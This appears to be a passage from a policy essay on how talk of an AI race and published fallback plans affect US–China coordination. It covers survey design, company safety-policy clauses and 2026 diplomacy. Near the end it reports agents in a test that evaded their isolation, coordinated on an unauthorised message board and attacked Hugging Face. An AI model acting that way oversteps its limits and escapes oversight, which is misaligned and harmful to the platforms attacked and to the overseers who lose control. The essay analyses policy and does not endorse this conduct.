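These three choices produce eight groups. In place of anything a group did not read, it would read a text of similar length on another subject, so that nobody reacted merely to reading more about AI. If the forecast lowers hopes but the fallback plan doesn't, authors could publish the plan without the forecast. If the fallback plan does harm only when people read it alone, authors could publish it together with a plan for an agreement.

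Participants would then estimate the chance that the United States and China will reach an agreement and keep it for five years. They would also guess how other people in their own country and in the other country answered. To measure behaviour as well as opinion, researchers could offer each person a small sum to keep, give to a group working towards an agreement, or give to one working on a fallback. They should also ask participants how dangerous they think a race would be, because a fallback might reassure people without changing their estimate of the odds of an agreement.

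The experiment would need to be large. Suppose people's estimates of the chance of an agreement typically vary by about 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point fall caused by the fallback plan, researchers would need about 4,900 participants. To test whether the agreement plan cancels a fall of that size, they would need nearly 20,000. A study of a few hundred people could reliably detect only larger effects, so a null result would be very weak evidence against a two-point fall.

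Officials and company employees matter more than a typical member of the public, but they are much harder to recruit. With 200 congressional staff, researchers could reliably detect only shifts of about 10 points or more. The study would still be worth doing, because a document that lowered officials' estimates from 30% to 20% could affect whether they paid for verification equipment.

Experiments should also vary who presents the fallback. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) tested different messages on 2,123 American voters. Trust and support for geoengineering depended more on whether the source belonged to the voter's own party than on how the message was framed. An AI fallback from a government official might weaken support for the first choice more than the same plan from an independent researcher,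 partly because the official could help carry it out.

A second stage could test whether a change in expectations leads to racing. Pairs of participants would play the report's first stag hunt for money. Some pairs would not see a fallback plan. In others, both players would see one, but neither would know whether the other had. In the rest, both would see it and each would know that the other had too. The payoffs would be the same in every group, so a safer race could not explain any additional racing. If players raced more only when each knew that the other had seen the plan, publishing it would cause harm that circulating it privately would avoid.

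Another group could play a version of the game with a safer race, where both sides get 3 instead of 2 if they both race. That would show whether people respond more to a better fallback or to hearing that somebody has one. The researchers should contact everyone again a month later, because a plan that lowers people's hopes only briefly is unlikely to prevent an agreement.

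## What has talk of a race done to AI policy so far?

Nobody has run that experiment, but people in Washington have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, long before Greenblatt published his ladder. Their decisions since then give some idea of what the talk did. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that the language of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it could crowd out careful discussion of how to build AI well. They also warned that it could start a real race, which would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety.

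### From a Chinese plan to an American argument

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 investigation by Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. Companies soon used these fears to seek funding and oppose restrictions. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who was not talking about superintelligence, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

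Under President Biden, fear of superintelligence joined these commercial motives. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Over the next two years, senior officials came to worry that whoever first built AGI would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters who spoke to these officials in January 2025 wrote that the officials had calculated every move to keep China "from beating us to the AI punch".

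President Trump's advisers still described AI as a race but redefined winning. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks said victory meant the world running on American technology. Biden's officials had used the race as a reason to keep chips from China, but Sacks used it to argue that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips. Since the race was used to justify opposite policies, other factors probably determined which policy each administration chose.

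People also cite the race to argue against regulating AI at home. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that a country should remove almost any rule that might slow its companies, because staying ahead of its rival matters most. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. The next month, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

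Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only under three assumptions:

- A lead gained by deregulating would last.
- Safety rules slow companies down a lot.
- A faster, less regulated industry makes the country safer overall.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That is a good reason not to give up safety rules for a short lead, but it also means the two countries are close. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each side's choice is most likely to depend on what it expects the other to do when the two are close.

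Examples of people using the race argument are much easier to find than decisions that depended on it. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said that America would lose to China without it, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, but the Republican Party had promised to do so in its platform six months earlier.

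The chip restrictions are a better candidate, because the officials responsible for them said that China was the reason. Funding for military AI may be another. The Pentagon's request for it more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, while defence contractors warned Congress about Chinese spending. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The failure of the ban on state laws shows that this isn't always true.

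### Is the competition real anyway?

Some people who dislike the phrase "arms race" still think the competition is real. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI didn't fit the usual definition of an arms race. But he thought countries were competing, and that their fear of falling behind could lead them to deploy systems before testing them properly. Others take the danger from China more seriously. Amodei has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. If China is trying to win, American officials who say so are only describing the situation.

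Transformer argues that the Chinese government mostly wants something other than AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity.

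Transformer also observes that Beijing has not brought the country's computing power together for a national project. This is weaker evidence that China isn't racing than it seems, because Washington hasn't done that either, and in America the companies are the ones racing. Spending is better evidence. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese companies have less capital and fewer advanced chips, so they may be spending what they can afford rather than what they want to. Assuming that China doesn't want what it can't yet build would be the opposite of the mistake American forecasters made during the missile gap, when they assumed that the Soviets wanted to build everything they could.

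In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", a claim they limit to what China says and does in public. They add that America hasn't raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip restrictions. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, which would be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

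Much of this case rests on the work of one researcher, Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues rely on him for the claim that Americans built and promoted the story almost entirely by themselves, and Transformer's article is based on a paper he co-wrote. The three sources are therefore not independent, though he has studied the question since 2018 and may well be right.

### What Chinese readers made of it

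There is little direct evidence of how people in China read American documents about the race. The best example is a reaction to the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when it came out. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

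If that is typical, an American document can weaken the people inside China who would support an agreement, even if it does not change what Chinese leaders expect America to do. Leahy and Gabe had a similar fear that cautious experts were weakening a pause in the West. But the remark about China comes from one unnamed person and was passed on by a critic of race talk.

The Chinese government's public response was more conciliatory. Days after the plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang used the same Shanghai conference to propose an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The proposal could have been sincere, or it could have been an easy way to look more reasonable than Washington. It required China to give up almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of whether Chinese leaders would accept limits on their own companies.

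After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' accounts of the agreement, which match almost word for word, except that the American one refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue". Beijing may simply have kept its usual vocabulary. It would also have had little reason to adopt a term that makes an ordinary industrial policy sound like a race to superintelligence.

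### Safety promises with a way out

AI companies have written clauses into their safety policies that let them relax a commitment if rivals don't match it. The first version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, allowed "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was near. By October 2024, the policy also covered ordinary competitors. If one reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that it would then add only a little to an existing danger. It promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and to press the US government to regulate.

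OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company said, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the situation had really changed, then announce the adjustment, make sure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Much like Anthropic, OpenAI reasoned that strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

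Critics saw the start of a race to the bottom. The last of OpenAI's conditions limits how far safeguards could fall. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and that OpenAI and another careful company are both at 8 when a third company releases a dangerous model at 3. Both could drop to 4, but neither could use the other's drop to justify going below 3. Even so, the least careful company's safeguards would determine how far the other two could drop.

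The condition about overall risk is also less strict than it sounds, because each company judges only its own contribution. If five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can say its share is small, although together they have added five points. OpenAI's clause also describes what the company may do if a rival is careless, but doesn't commit the company to stronger safeguards if a rival adopts them.

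Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously committed to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In its new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to Time, the company would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

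That is close to the reasoning of a hunter in a stag hunt who won't stay at his post alone. But under the new condition, if two companies each believe the other is ahead, neither has to stop. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

These clauses matter more to the critics' argument than most researchers' plans do, because the companies that write them can carry them out. A rival that reads one learns that careful companies will not stay careful alone for long, though it could probably have guessed that. A company that loosens its safeguards openly and under stated conditions is also easier to hold to account than one that does so quietly. Amodei has since made a promise that does not mention rivals, writing in his November essay that "we would stop" if Anthropic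 ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. However, an essay binds the company less than a policy does.

### Coordination in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many fallbacks had been published. Anthropic had revised its policy, OpenAI's clause was more than a year old, and *AI 2040* had come out in July, after Greenblatt's ladder. Yet 2026 was the best year so far for coordination, when it should have been a bad one if such documents make coordination look hopeless. Anthropic published an essay in June on having an option to pause, and several larger steps followed.

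| 2026 | Step | What it asks of the participants |
|---|---|---|
| September | Amodei's pacing proposal | Anthropic admits outside evaluators. Limits on pace need other companies and governments. |
| 24–25 September | US–China talks in Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Outside evaluators and oversight by boards, with no legal force |
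| 19 November | US–China talks in Shenzhen | Humans involved in major military decisions |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

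Rival companies accepted part of this. At the end of the month, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. That is close to Amodei's first step, but the accord left the companies to police themselves and put no limit on their pace. The same day, OpenAI launched a set of products meant to make AI more independent. It also said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

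Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done. A vague mention of future "laws or regulations" allows for something stronger.

The two governments' progress was also limited. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The new incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The channel was still unfinished about a week before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that he hoped to build it with China and to compare methods for testing models,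 according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026).

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement, about nuclear weapons, two years earlier. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader understanding on AI safety, but Bessent gave details only about the agreement on military decisions.

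Both governments kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened its restrictions on chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on the day of the summit, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

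Nothing in the table binds two rivals to pause or slow down, which is the kind of agreement that matters most here. Countries that intend to race can still want a hotline. After 1963, the United States went on adding long-range missiles for four years and the Soviet Union for nine. The events of 2026 are good evidence that race talk and published fallbacks don't rule out all cooperation. But they are weak evidence about a slowdown, which would require both sides to give up much more, and we can't tell from them how much further the talks might have gone if nobody had published a fallback.

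### Whose plans reached Washington?

There is little sign that fallback plans like Greenblatt's influenced these decisions. The race story was already well established when he published his ladder in October 2025. By then, the United States had restricted chip exports, revoked Biden's order and declared in an official plan that it was racing. The officials and executives quoted by Transformer and Abiri talk about Chinese ambitions, Chinese spending and DeepSeek, but none cites a plan for surviving a race. Neither source was looking for one, so this doesn't prove that officials never read any, but a plan that shaped these decisions would probably have been mentioned somewhere.

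People worried about AI safety did help spread the race story in another way. Transformer reports that several people behind the 2022 chip restrictions had overlapped at CSET and the White House's science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks, funded CSET and RAND, which appear to have helped shape the Biden administration's thinking. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) People in these circles who believed superintelligence would be extremely dangerous often also believed that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else.

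Two essays from 2024 turned those beliefs into plans. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged America to compete fiercely, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the country could use some of its lead to work on safety, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a group of democracies advance quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't attack before America has won, and if the American government then cares enough about safety to use its lead for it.

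These documents fit the critics' description better than any others from the AI safety world. Unlike Plan D, they recommend that a government race as a first choice and leave an agreement until after it has won. A government that followed them would buy chips, build data centres and restrict exports, all of which a rival can see, while a company team that followed Plan D would do almost nothing visible from Beijing. Alexander's Plan C falls in between, since it depends on keeping certain companies ahead. The history of these essays gives some support to Buterin's worry about how ambitious people would use the plan.

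Even so, the essays can't have caused the chip restrictions, which began about two years earlier. They probably gave officials better arguments for an existing policy. Without any of these writers, companies would still have wanted contracts and fewer rules, and China would still have had its 2017 plan.

### Did incidents matter more than arguments?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

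Amodei said two things convinced him to call for slower progress. One was this attack, and the other was that AI had begun to advance much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because, he said, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. None of these reasons concerns whether an agreement looked achievable.

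The White House accord also came soon after the incidents. Basu calls it Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". For the companies, the incidents explain the change much better than arguments about fallbacks do, because the fallbacks were in print both before and after July.

Incidents explain less of what happened between the American and Chinese governments. In the spring, months before the Hugging Face attack, Transformer mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were already considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Around the same time, Bessent joined in criticism of Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just held a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for more cooperation. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. By September,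 he was working with Chinese officials on the incident channel.

Relations between the two countries had improved for other reasons. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, mostly about trade, and could add AI to the existing agenda. The attack may still have influenced what they chose to discuss, since a channel for reporting incidents is an obvious thing to want after one. In the weeks before the September summit, politicians and people in the industry were also increasingly calling for regulation, probably in part because of the incidents.

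The attack changed Amodei's view of the danger more than his view of China. He still wants America to keep restricting chip exports while it seeks Beijing's cooperation on safety. An incident can make a race look more dangerous without making a rival look more trustworthy, and a government that was determined to race may then start to care what its rival will do. If more incidents have that effect on leaders, a pessimistic document from an official source could do more damage than it would have done in 2025.
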